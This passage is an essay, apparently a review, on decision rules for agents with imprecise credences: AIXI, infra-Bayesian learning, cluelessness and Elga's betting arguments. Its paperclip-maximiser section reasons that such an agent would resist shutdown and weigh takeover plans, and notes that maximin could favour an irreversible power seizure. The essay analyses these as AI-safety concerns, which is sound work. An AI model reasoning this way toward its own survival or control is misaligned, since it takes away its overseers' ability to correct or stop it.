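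The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives the same figure without a search through the credal set. It goes up the scale of utility and weights each part by the probability that the agent is sure to have of getting at least that much:

Choquet value = 1 × 20 + 1/4 × (100 − 20) = 40

The agent is certain to get at least 20 but is assured only a 1/4 probability of getting the further 80. Treating the missing half differently gives different values.

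| Treatment of the missing 1/2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 40 |
| Death, with a utility of 0 | 30 |
| Death, with a utility of 50 | 55 |
| Ignore it and rescale A and B to 1/2 each | 60 |

Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value always equals an ordinary expected utility in which each unfinished history counts as its worst continuation. In the example, the agent would get 40 if death had a utility of 20. They also prove that if rewards are never negative and can be zero, the Choquet value is exactly AIXI's standard value, because the worst continuation then adds no reward, just like death. In such environments, standard AIXI therefore already maximises a worst case over a credal set.

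If a program can approximate the agent's utility function and beliefs from below, by producing better and better lower bounds, it can do the same for the highest Choquet value the agent can achieve.

This treatment doesn't generally work for the death reading when death is better than the worst continuation. For instance, an agent that loses one unit of reward at every step is better off if its history ends. No Choquet integral over complete histories can represent all such preferences, and a program generally can't approximate the agent's value from below. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied in 2016 how agents with negative rewards can become suicidal under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, agents don't have this incentive, because the missing probability might stand for further losses.

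Planning for the worst case can also make an agent bolder. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step. Another gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death. If missing probability means ignorance about what follows, the risky action is worth 4/3, because no reward in this environment is below 1 and so even the worst continuation gives 1 per step. The worst-case planner therefore takes the risky action, which an agent that treats missing probability as death avoids.

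If every action leaves the same amount of probability missing, the worst continuation lowers all their values equally, so the agent isn't paralysed and chooses by what its hypotheses do predict. If the amounts differ, the agent may take drastic action to stay in situations that its hypotheses can predict. For example, if the worst continuation has a utility of −1,000, an action that reduces the missing probability by one percentage point gains roughly 10 units. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that the agent should behave this way, since ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

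### Models that leave things open

Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that the true environment is one of the agent's models. A real agent can hardly meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and much else that is at least as complicated. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need far more computation than the agent has. A Bayesian agent whose models are all false can become confident in a bad one.

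Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. Its models can be incomplete without being false. For each action, a model gives a set of distributions over what might happen, and the model is true as long as the actual distribution always lies in that set. The actual distribution may change from day to day or depend on what the agent did before.

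*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but how they divide these between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The program can learn the average total and make no assumption about how the trips divide. It then looks for the timings that minimise average waiting times if the trips divide in the worst way. Kosoy notes that this is mathematically a game against an opponent, but the opponent only represents caution about what the model leaves unspecified.

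The measure of success is regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the model:

regret = T × (highest worst-case reward per round) − (expected total reward in the least favourable environment that fits the model)

Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the best of their guarantees, or more. Suppose one true model guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and a more informative one guarantees 0.7. The agent's average reward must approach at least 0.7, so it can't rely on the less informative model forever.

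Kosoy's algorithm achieves this partly by extending a standard optimistic method. That method tries the option with the most favourable estimate, so the agent either does well or learns that the estimate was wrong. Kosoy's agent assumes that the most favourable model is true, but plans for the worst case that model allows.

### What the regret bounds add

For models with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. The result covers cases with infinitely many options, where a small change in an action may change the outcome abruptly. It uses a modest standard, comparing the agent with the best guarantee rather than the best fixed action in hindsight. Kosoy also found that the agent usually needs to observe more than its reward,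 for example the number of trips on each road.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class of models. They identified a quantity that largely determines whether an agent can learn a given class. It is based on how much the agent could lose while it can't yet tell the models apart. For tasks made up of repeated episodes of several steps each, they lowered the bound on regret over T episodes from a multiple of T^(2/3) to a multiple of √T. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. They have no efficient algorithm for this, and it isn't known whether one exists.

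The method makes forecasts with an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor that profits reliably if the model is true and the market's forecasts differ from it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits if the forecasts of reward are too high. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can profit forever, and the forecasts must become accurate and stop overestimating reward.

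*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler task, in which a learner predicts labels and may name several at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. The lowest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee in N rounds is constant, grows as √N, or is N, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the class of hypotheses. Over 10,000 rounds, that means roughly a handful of mistakes, a hundred, or one every round.

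We can infer little from these bounds about extreme actions. A model's guarantee applies in every round or episode, whatever the agent did before, so no mistake can spoil its future. Cohen and Hutter note that useful regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because of traps. If one of two indistinguishable doors leads to permanent ruin, no agent can learn which one before choosing. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't rule out drastic actions either, because an agent using maximin can still choose one whose results are well known, as it did with the thoroughly tested replacement program.

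### An agent that avoids traps

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without lasting states. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent adds the value they had under each distribution in its set to a running score for that distribution. Suppose a plan was worth 10 under one distribution, with 8 coming from futures now ruled out, and 12 under another, with 3 from those futures. The remaining futures contribute 2 and 9, but the agent still compares 10 with 12, so its later judgement of the plan agrees with its original one.

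In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms. It knew only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities could change at every step. It always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of 0.4. Even a long run of better results from the first arm would not have made it switch, because an adversary might have arranged those results to lure it into switching. The agent was this inflexible because it had a single model with nothing in it to learn. If it also had a model in which the first arm always pays out with a probability of at least 0.6, and that model were true, an agent with low regret would have to take advantage of that arm.

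Another test included a trap. One arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the precise agents had an exact credence.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
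|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Precise, with a credence of 0.99 in risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Precise, with a credence of 0.01 in risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Precise, with a credence of 0.01 in risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case planner did show a kind of paralysis. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so its regret of 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm. In the mostly risky worlds, its advantage came entirely from the other agent's bad credence. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm adds about 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, while each pull that avoids it adds 0.4 in a safe one. A precise agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever its credence in a risky world was above 0.04.

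## Agents whose goals reach far into the future

In these tests, the agent learned what each pull had earned before making the next. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future gets no such feedback, because most of what it values will happen long after it has chosen. If its probabilities are imprecise, the expected values of its options may cover such wide ranges that it can rank almost none of them. Philosophers call this cluelessness. They have discussed it mainly for impartial altruists, who want the best consequences for everyone, whenever and wherever they live, but the reasoning may apply to any agent with long-range goals.

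### Simple and complex cluelessness

Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them get home slightly later and delay other people, and before long a delay of a few seconds changes which child some couple conceives. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that everything this child and the child's descendants do is then among the effects of helping. These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total of 10,000 effects will be about 80 units from zero on average.

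Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The agent should have the same credence in both, so they don't affect the difference in expected value between the two acts. James Lenman, who raised the problem in 2000, objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credences whenever the evidence favours neither side. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, it gives red a probability of 1/2 when the alternatives are red and not red, but 1/10 when they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, because even interpreting medical trials depends on one, and that it clearly applies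 to the old lady.

Complex cluelessness arises when an agent has some reason to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and a larger population may be good or bad. Foreign funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so no principle of indifference justifies treating them as equal.

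Greaves suggests representing such an agent with a credal set whose members disagree about which option is best. Maximality then permits either option. She thinks this makes the decision too much like a choice between equally good options, which nobody agonises over. She prefers the view that it is indeterminate whether either option is permitted, but she doesn't rule out the orthodox reply that the agent should settle on exact credences. She notes that taking a job or giving up caffeine can have the same structure, and few people feel paralysed by those choices.

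### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets and, by one estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The choice may seem easy for an impartial altruist, but Mogensen argues that it isn't. His argument has three premises:

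1. Under any reasonable probability distribution, the difference in expected value between the two donations comes almost entirely from their long-term effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so poor that the agent should have a credal set, with some distributions that favour each charity.
3. The agent should follow maximality, so it should prefer an option only if every distribution favours it.

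The agent therefore need not prefer either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for many other health charities. He also doubts that an altruist would be required to support projects aimed at the distant future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, because nobody can observe whether they work over thousands of years. Maximality would forbid such projects only if some alternative were better under every distribution.

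The argument depends most on the second premise. Mogensen supports it with conflicting studies of whether saving children raises or lowers the population, and with arguments that a larger population would produce more inventions but put more strain on the environment. He admits that he can't prove that a rational agent's credal set must be so wide, because nobody has a good theory of how evidence determines its width. He claims only that the third premise is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

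### How an unknown effect swamps a known one

The first premise depends on how large the future might be. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies a future of about 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose a donation is certain to save one life now, but might also raise or lower the risk of extinction very slightly. The table compares donating with not donating.

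| Largest change in extinction risk, up or down | Long-term effect, in lives | Total effect, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁷ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | −10 to 10 | −9 to 11 |
| 1 in 10¹² | −10,000 to 10,000 | −9,999 to 10,001 |

In the first row, donating is better under every distribution, so maximality requires it. In the other two rows, the life saved shifts the range up by one but leaves part of it below zero, so maximality permits either choice. A larger donation doesn't change this if it increases both effects in proportion.

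A precise agent always has an answer, but that answer may depend on tiny differences in its credences. It values donating at −1 life if it thinks the donation raises the risk of extinction by 2 in 10¹⁶, and at 3 lives if it thinks the donation lowers the risk by the same amount. It would act on its answer even if it had no good reason to choose one of these credences over the other.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

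Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another source of uncertainty, which he calls unawareness. An agent may not have thought of some possible outcomes at all, and may think of others only in vague terms, such as "AI takes over the world", that cover futures of very different value. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) therefore proposes an expected value that allows for unawareness and is usually a range.

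Suppose outcomes that an agent hasn't thought of have a total probability of 10 per cent, and that its action might raise or lower their average value by up to 200 units. These outcomes then add between −20 and 20 units to the action's expected value, which could outweigh a known gain of 5. AIXI's missing probability has a similar effect, but Wyeth and Hutter's agents have a utility for every complete history, whereas an unaware agent can't assign utilities to outcomes it can't describe.

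In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, DiGiovanni (2026) defends indeterminate beliefs because an exact number would be arbitrary. He agrees that we shouldn't reject a number just because it is hard to find, but he claims that the evidence favours no single number, so further thought wouldn't uncover one. A common objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make its average exactly zero. Each new consideration we discover should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so the unknown effects no longer cancel out.

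Critics also object that people make sensible everyday choices despite being unaware of a great deal. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive judgements when people understand what determines the result and have a record of success in similar cases, as when a builder chooses a beam. Someone trying to improve the whole future meets neither condition, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad.

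DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. But he says the argument applies to "any very far-reaching value system", which would include the values of many imagined AI systems.

### The clueless paperclip maximiser

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* for essays and comments on DiGiovanni's argument. One contribution, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, asks whether an agent that wants only paperclips should be clueless too. If it should, cluelessness conflicts with instrumental convergence, because an agent that can't rank any two actions has no reason to seek power or stay alive.

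According to the comment, it is hard to believe that an agent couldn't justify learning more, especially about how to stop being clueless. Learning works in much the same way in many fields, and it is unclear why it should become useless when the subject is the good of everyone. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly argues that it is far too early to give up on further inquiry, because the difficulty of a question doesn't show that no investigation, however careful, could lead to a reasonable judgement about it.

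Learning can go wrong, however. In a passage quoted in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, DiGiovanni imagines someone who spends their free time looking for a reliable way to improve the future. The search may draw their attention to a plan that turns out worse than what they would otherwise have done. New evidence can also widen an imprecise agent's range of credences, an effect called dilation. According to the comment, such cases exist but probably don't undermine learning in general, since a future self may be similar enough to the present one for the agent to trust it.

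Thinking first can also make an agent's choice safer without making it better under every distribution. Suppose the agent will find a plan with an expected value between 1 and 3 if it thinks first, and will follow a plan with an expected value between −5 and 10 if it doesn't. The first plan has a positive expected value under every distribution, but the second does better under some of them, so maximality doesn't require the agent to think.

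The case for gathering resources is similar. Money and skilled people are useful for many plans, and an agent can keep them until it knows more. One essay in the competition adds that new considerations have overturned specific plans more often than they have overturned general efforts to learn and save. But resources can also make a bad plan worse. If a plan is worth between −9 and 11 and extra resources double its effects, the range becomes −18 to 22, so under the most pessimistic distribution the resources lower the plan's value by 9. The agent could avoid this loss by leaving the resources unused, but under maximality its future self may choose any plan that isn't ruled out, so the agent can't be sure they will stay unused.

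The earlier argument that a living agent can always do as well as a dead one by doing nothing is weaker for an agent with imprecise probabilities. Some distributions in its credal set may predict that its future self will act and do harm, and under those distributions staying alive has lower expected value than dying. An altruistic agent that follows maximality might therefore have no preference for survival. A precise agent that trusts its future self to maximise by the same standards does not have this problem.

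### Does a countable goal help?

A paperclip maximiser avoids some of the altruist's difficulties. DiGiovanni distinguishes unawareness of how good different futures are from unawareness of how an action affects which future occurs. Altruists have both kinds. They disagree about whether a larger population is better, for example, and may have no idea how to value unfamiliar kinds of minds. A paperclip maximiser can compare any two futures if it knows how many paperclips each contains.

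An agent that maximises the number of paperclips still has to predict how its actions will change that number. If the reachable universe could hold 10⁴⁰ paperclips, a change of one in 10³⁰ in the chance of filling it is worth ten billion paperclips. Such a change could outweigh a factory's output this year, just as the life saved by a donation was outweighed. A countable goal narrows the ranges much more if the count comes soon. An agent that wants to maximise this month's output can try a method, count the results and try another, so it can meet both of DiGiovanni's conditions for trusting its judgement.

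An agent can sometimes compare its options even when its credences span wide ranges. Consider an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Hardly anyone else wants this, so it will almost certainly not happen without the agent or a successor that shares its goal. Suppose the agent's credences in eventual success range from one in a billion to 1/2 if it keeps running, and from zero to one in a trillion if people shut it down. The lowest value in the first range is a thousand times the highest value in the second, so the agent prefers survival under every distribution. Maximality therefore requires it to resist shutdown if resisting takes few resources and doesn't make later defeat much more likely.

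An altruistic agent may be unsure whether its survival makes a good future more or less likely, because many people also want a good future and may achieve it without the agent's help. The value of power can be clearer to an agent whose goal nobody else shares, because the outcome depends more on that agent.

The agent may lose this advantage if people might replace it with a better paperclip maximiser, because its credences in success after shutdown could then run as high as 0.6 and the two ranges would overlap. It may also be unable to choose between ways of gaining power. If it thinks an immediate takeover attempt has a 10 to 60 per cent chance of success and a patient plan has a 20 to 50 per cent chance, maximality may permit either. Even if it is clueless about which method to use, it may still have good reason to survive and gain control.

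### Is maximality too strict?

Much of the debate concerned the decision rule. In one contestant's example, an action might prevent a group from being tortured for life, but under one distribution it instead adds a nanosecond of torture. Maximality then permits doing nothing, however strongly all the other distributions favour acting. Maximality is also too sensitive to small changes. Suppose the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −0.01 to 1,000,000. Maximality permits either choice, but if weak new evidence raises the lower end to 0.01, the action becomes compulsory. The boundaries of a credal set are usually vague, so whether the lower end falls above or below zero may be arbitrary.

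Defenders reply that the agent has no basis for counting or weighting the distributions in its set. If it had evidence that most of them favoured one side, it should already have used that evidence to narrow the set. One of the competition's judges suggested that "better" may be vague. In that case there is no sharp jump at zero, but the agent still has to choose a cutoff when it acts.

The contestant's alternative is to let one option be better than another to a degree. In the simplest version, an action's degree of betterness over doing nothing is

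degree = midpoint of the range ÷ half its width

and it is 1 or −1 if the whole range lies on one side of zero. For the donation worth between −9 and 11 lives, the degree is 1/10 = 0.1. If the range is −9,999 to 10,001, it is 0.0001. The direct benefit still counts in favour of donating, but counts for less as the uncertainty grows.

The contestant suggests ranking two uncertain options by their midpoints unless one is better under every distribution. A Hurwicz agent with a pessimism of 1/2 does the same, and the rule has a similar drawback. Each column of the table is a different probability distribution at a corner of the credal set.

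| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The background is the same in both cases and lies outside the agent's control, but adding it makes the agent switch from A to B. The contestant accepts that avoiding maximality's verdicts may have this drawback and notes that other graded rules may not share it. DiGiovanni's supporters could also reply that the ends of the range are often too vague to locate a midpoint. If the ends of the range from −9,999 to 10,001 are uncertain by even a few lives, the midpoint could be on either side of zero.

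Another objection is that a third option may be better than Make-A-Wish. Mogensen notes that if a distribution ranks Make-A-Wish above bednets because it predicts harmful population growth, it may rank family planning higher still. If every distribution ranks some other option above Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility forbids donating to Make-A-Wish, just as it forbade the generalist program. Maximality can still permit the donation, because the best alternative may vary between distributions. Mogensen also doubts that suitable alternatives always exist, since many programmes that looked sensible have failed or done harm.

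Another contestant used coin tosses to extend this point. Suppose an agent can save 100 lives if some claim is true, 100 lives if it is false, or one life for certain, and its credence in the claim runs from below 0.01 to above 0.99. As with the generalist program, maximality permits saving the one life for certain, unless the agent can toss a coin to choose between the other two options, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But after the coin lands, the agent again has no preference between the option the coin selected and saving one life. A judge thought that no rule should require an agent to value a toss in this way, but admitted that he had no better rule.

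### What a clueless agent may do

Many of DiGiovanni's readers conclude that cluelessness makes no difference, because if no action is better than any other, they may as well follow their best guess. He replies that once they admit they are guessing, they have more reason to consult other values. They might also ignore the consequences they are clueless about and judge by the rest, which he calls bracketing. Someone who brackets when deciding whether to make the donation counts only the life saved, and so donates. A paperclip maximiser that bracketed distant effects would run its factory well and probably have much less reason to take over the world.

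Maximality doesn't require an agent to do either. An agent that wants only paperclips has no other values, and if its credal set leaves an immediate takeover attempt and a patient plan unranked, it may choose the takeover. It could also pick one distribution from its set and always maximise expected value under it. Every choice would then be E-admissible, and the agent would behave like an ordinary precise maximiser, taking the same extreme actions. Wilkinson's precise agent, whose options have no defined expected value, is also free to act drastically, since it can't rank restraint above anything else.

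According to the coin-toss argument, E-admissibility may even favour extremes, because the options easiest to defend as the best under some distribution are often extreme ones, such as giving away all one's money. Giving everything is best under a distribution on which each extra dollar is expected to do more good than harm, and giving nothing is best if the reverse holds. A moderate gift is best only if extra dollars stop doing more good than harm at about that amount. An agent that hedges between large and uncertain projects may therefore choose an option that is not best under any distribution in its set.

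Other rules restrain some agents. Bewley's inertia would keep an altruistic agent from a drastic plan worth between −9 and 11, as long as its designers had specified the status quo. It wouldn't stop the paperclip maximiser from resisting shutdown, because resisting is better under every distribution. Maximin gives no general protection either, because carrying on as before also has unknown effects on the distant future. A maximin agent would irreversibly seize power if doing so were worth between −1,000 and 2,000 and carrying on were worth between −5,000 and 3,000.

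## Sure losses and unwanted information

The choice rules for credal sets give little dependable guidance about the far future. Some philosophers think they cause problems even in much smaller decisions, and conclude that a perfectly rational agent would have precise credences. A traditional argument for this kind of conclusion uses a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, instead describes bets that together guarantee a gain, and argues that an imprecise agent may turn them all down.

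### Refusing a sure five dollars

Suppose someone offers an agent two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The agent's utility is linear in money. It knows that both offers are coming and that its opinion about the rain won't change in between. If it accepts both bets, it will win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, for a sure gain of $5.

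If p is the agent's credence in rain, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. A precise agent therefore accepts Bet A if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise agent never refuses both bets. It may refuse one of them, though. With a credence of 0.9, for example, it prefers Bet B alone, worth $12.50, to the sure $5 from taking both.

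Now suppose the agent's credences in rain run from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the agent to refuse Bet A and, a moment later, to refuse Bet B. It then gains nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5. Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would do this, because accepting both bets is better whether or not it rains. He offers no further argument for this premise, but asks readers to imagine such an agent and judge for themselves.

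Some defenders of imprecision judge it differently. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, denied that a rational agent must choose by the same distribution on both occasions. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld repeated a remark he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who won't take either side of a bet at 1 to 2. He didn't know whether this was cowardice, but he was sure that cowards could be rational.

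### Judging the bets as one plan

A more popular reply is that the agent should judge its choices together, since it knows about both offers from the start.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | $0 |
| Accept only Bet A | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Accept only Bet B | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Accept both bets | $5 |

Maximality forbids only the first of the four plans, because accepting both bets is better under every distribution. The difficulty arises when an agent has refused Bet A, intending to accept Bet B, and must then choose whether to accept it.

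Elga imagines an agent, Sally, who cares only about money. He compares the case where she has refused Bet A with a case where nobody offered it. Bet B's consequences for her and her beliefs about the rain are the same in both cases. He infers that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one case and let her refuse it in the other. Guilt about breaking a plan would give her a reason to keep it, but then she would care about something besides money. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational by itself and only the pair is irrational.

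This argument assumes that only future consequences can affect what an agent ought to do. Philosophers who defend resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject that assumption. They point out that agents who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than agents who reconsider at every step. Elga sides with Michael Bratman, who objects that sticking to a plan that no longer serves one's desires is a kind of rule worship. This is an old dispute in the theory of choice over time, and the two bets don't resolve it.

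Another proposal is that acting changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that refuses Bet A would discard every distribution under which the bet was worth taking. Its credences in rain would then run from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bet B is worth taking at every credence in that range. But on this proposal, someone who puts on a rain poncho must become confident that it will rain, even though putting on a poncho is not evidence about the weather.

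The agent could also bet as though its credence were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact credence, it is odd to claim that the evidence fixes an exact price.

### Elga's concession about maximin

Elga's original list of rules that permit both refusals included maximin. He withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), after correspondence with Seidenfeld and a similar criticism from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent that knows its own rule can work backwards from the second offer:

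- If it has accepted Bet A, its position might be worth as little as −$5. Adding Bet B turns this into a sure $5, so it will accept Bet B.
- If it has refused Bet A, Bet B might be worth as little as −$7.50, so it will refuse Bet B and have nothing.

The agent therefore accepts Bet A and then Bet B. An agent that follows maximin passes Elga's test without precise credences, provided that it foresees the second offer. If it didn't foresee Bet B, it would refuse Bet A because of its worst case, and then refuse Bet B as well. The same backward reasoning doesn't help an agent that follows maximality, since it is still free to refuse Bet B after accepting Bet A.

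The maximin rule has another drawback, which Elga mentions in the errata. It can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

### How evidence can make a fair coin ambiguous

Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and hidden the result, so the agent has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. Let X be a proposition that has nothing to do with the coin and about which the agent knows very little, so its credences in X run from 0.1 to 0.9. A reliable informant who knows how the coin landed and whether X is true then tells the agent only whether the two match. They match if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false.

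Under a distribution that gives X probability q, the chance of agreement is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. The probability of heads, given that the two agree, is therefore

0.5q ÷ 0.5 = q

Since q runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent's credences in heads now do too. If the informant reports disagreement, the probability of heads is 1 − q, which covers the same range. The agent therefore knows beforehand that either answer will replace its exact credence in heads with this wide range. This dilation happens because the answer links the coin to X, so the agent becomes as ignorant about the coin as it was about X.

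Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning 60 if it is right and losing 40 if it is wrong. Before it hears from the informant, the bet is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 under every distribution, so a maximin agent accepts it. After either answer, the bet's value ranges from −30 to 50 across the distributions, so a maximin agent refuses it. The agent can foresee this refusal, so it values betting without the answer at 10 and hearing the answer first at 0, and it would pay any amount below 10 to keep the informant quiet.

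### Good's theorem

A precise agent wouldn't do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Evidence is free in his sense if getting it costs nothing and leaves the agent's options and the values of their outcomes unchanged. If E stands for each thing the agent might learn, the theorem is

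sum over E of [P(E) × highest expected utility given E] ≥ highest expected utility without learning

The inequality holds because, whatever the agent learns, it could still take the action it would have taken without learning it. The expected value of doing so is exactly the right-hand side. If the agent instead chooses the best action after each possible finding, its expected value is at least as high.

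For example, suppose a precise agent has a credence of 0.7 in X. If it hears that the coin and X agree, its credence in heads rises to 0.7 and it takes the bet, which is now worth 30. If it hears that they disagree, its credence in heads falls to 0.3 and it declines the bet, which is now worth −10. Hearing the answer first is therefore worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 on average, compared with 10 for betting without hearing it, even though the answer may be unfavourable.

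Even a precise agent can rationally refuse to learn something. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express*, who has good reason not to want to hear who did it. This evidence isn't free in Good's sense, because it would spoil the book.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will respond to the evidence correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an expected-utility maximiser without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free evidence. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.7 in X thinks it might read the informant's answer backwards. If it did, it would bet only when the coin and X disagreed, for an average of −5. If the agent assigns probability r to this mistake, hearing the answer is worth 15(1 − r) − 5r, which is less than 10 when r is above 0.25.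 A precise agent that distrusts its own reasoning enough would therefore also pay not to hear the answer.

### May an imprecise agent pay for ignorance?

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that Good's guarantee fails for imprecise agents. Bradley and Steele asked whether some choice rule could restore it, and found that maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

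The bet on heads shows the difference. Suppose the agent can pay 5 to keep the informant quiet, which reduces the value of betting in ignorance from 10 to 5. If it hears the answer instead, maximality will permit it either to bet or to decline, and it can't predict which it will do. Under the distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9, hearing the answer is worth 25 if the agent later bets only when the coin and X agree, and −15 if it bets only when they disagree. Paying is worth 5, which lies between these values, so the agent may either pay or listen.

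To prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid learning, Bradley and Steele treat each distribution in the credal set as a precise agent. By Good's theorem, that agent would expect to do at least as well by learning if it alone controlled the later choice. Maximality always permits the action it would then pick. So, under every distribution, learning might turn out at least as well as not learning, and maximality can't rule out learning.

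A credal set is often pictured as a committee, with each distribution as a member. Every member would want to hear the evidence if it could make the later decision alone. But the whole committee makes that decision, and because each member has to allow for what the committee may choose, the members may not all favour learning. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he can't rely on his later self to stay on the ship.

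They conclude that rationality should forbid only rules that *require* an agent to avoid free evidence. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise agents does better than maximality. Rules that rank every pair of options, such as maximin, must violate the independence axiom, which is the sure-thing principle's counterpart for lotteries. An agent whose preferences reverse in violation of that axiom will have to pay to avoid information in some situation. This is a modest defence, and it may not reassure someone who has to rely on the agent, because an agent that is permitted to pay to avoid information will sometimes do so.

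Another response is to let the agent disregard what it learns. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) argues that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. The updating method of Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent has a similar effect here. When the informant reports agreement, this agent still counts what its plan would have earned if the coin and X had disagreed. Its original plan of betting after either answer is therefore still worth 10 under every distribution, and it places the bet. It has no reason to pay the informant to stay silent, but it judges its present options partly by events it knows didn't happen.

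### The off-switch game

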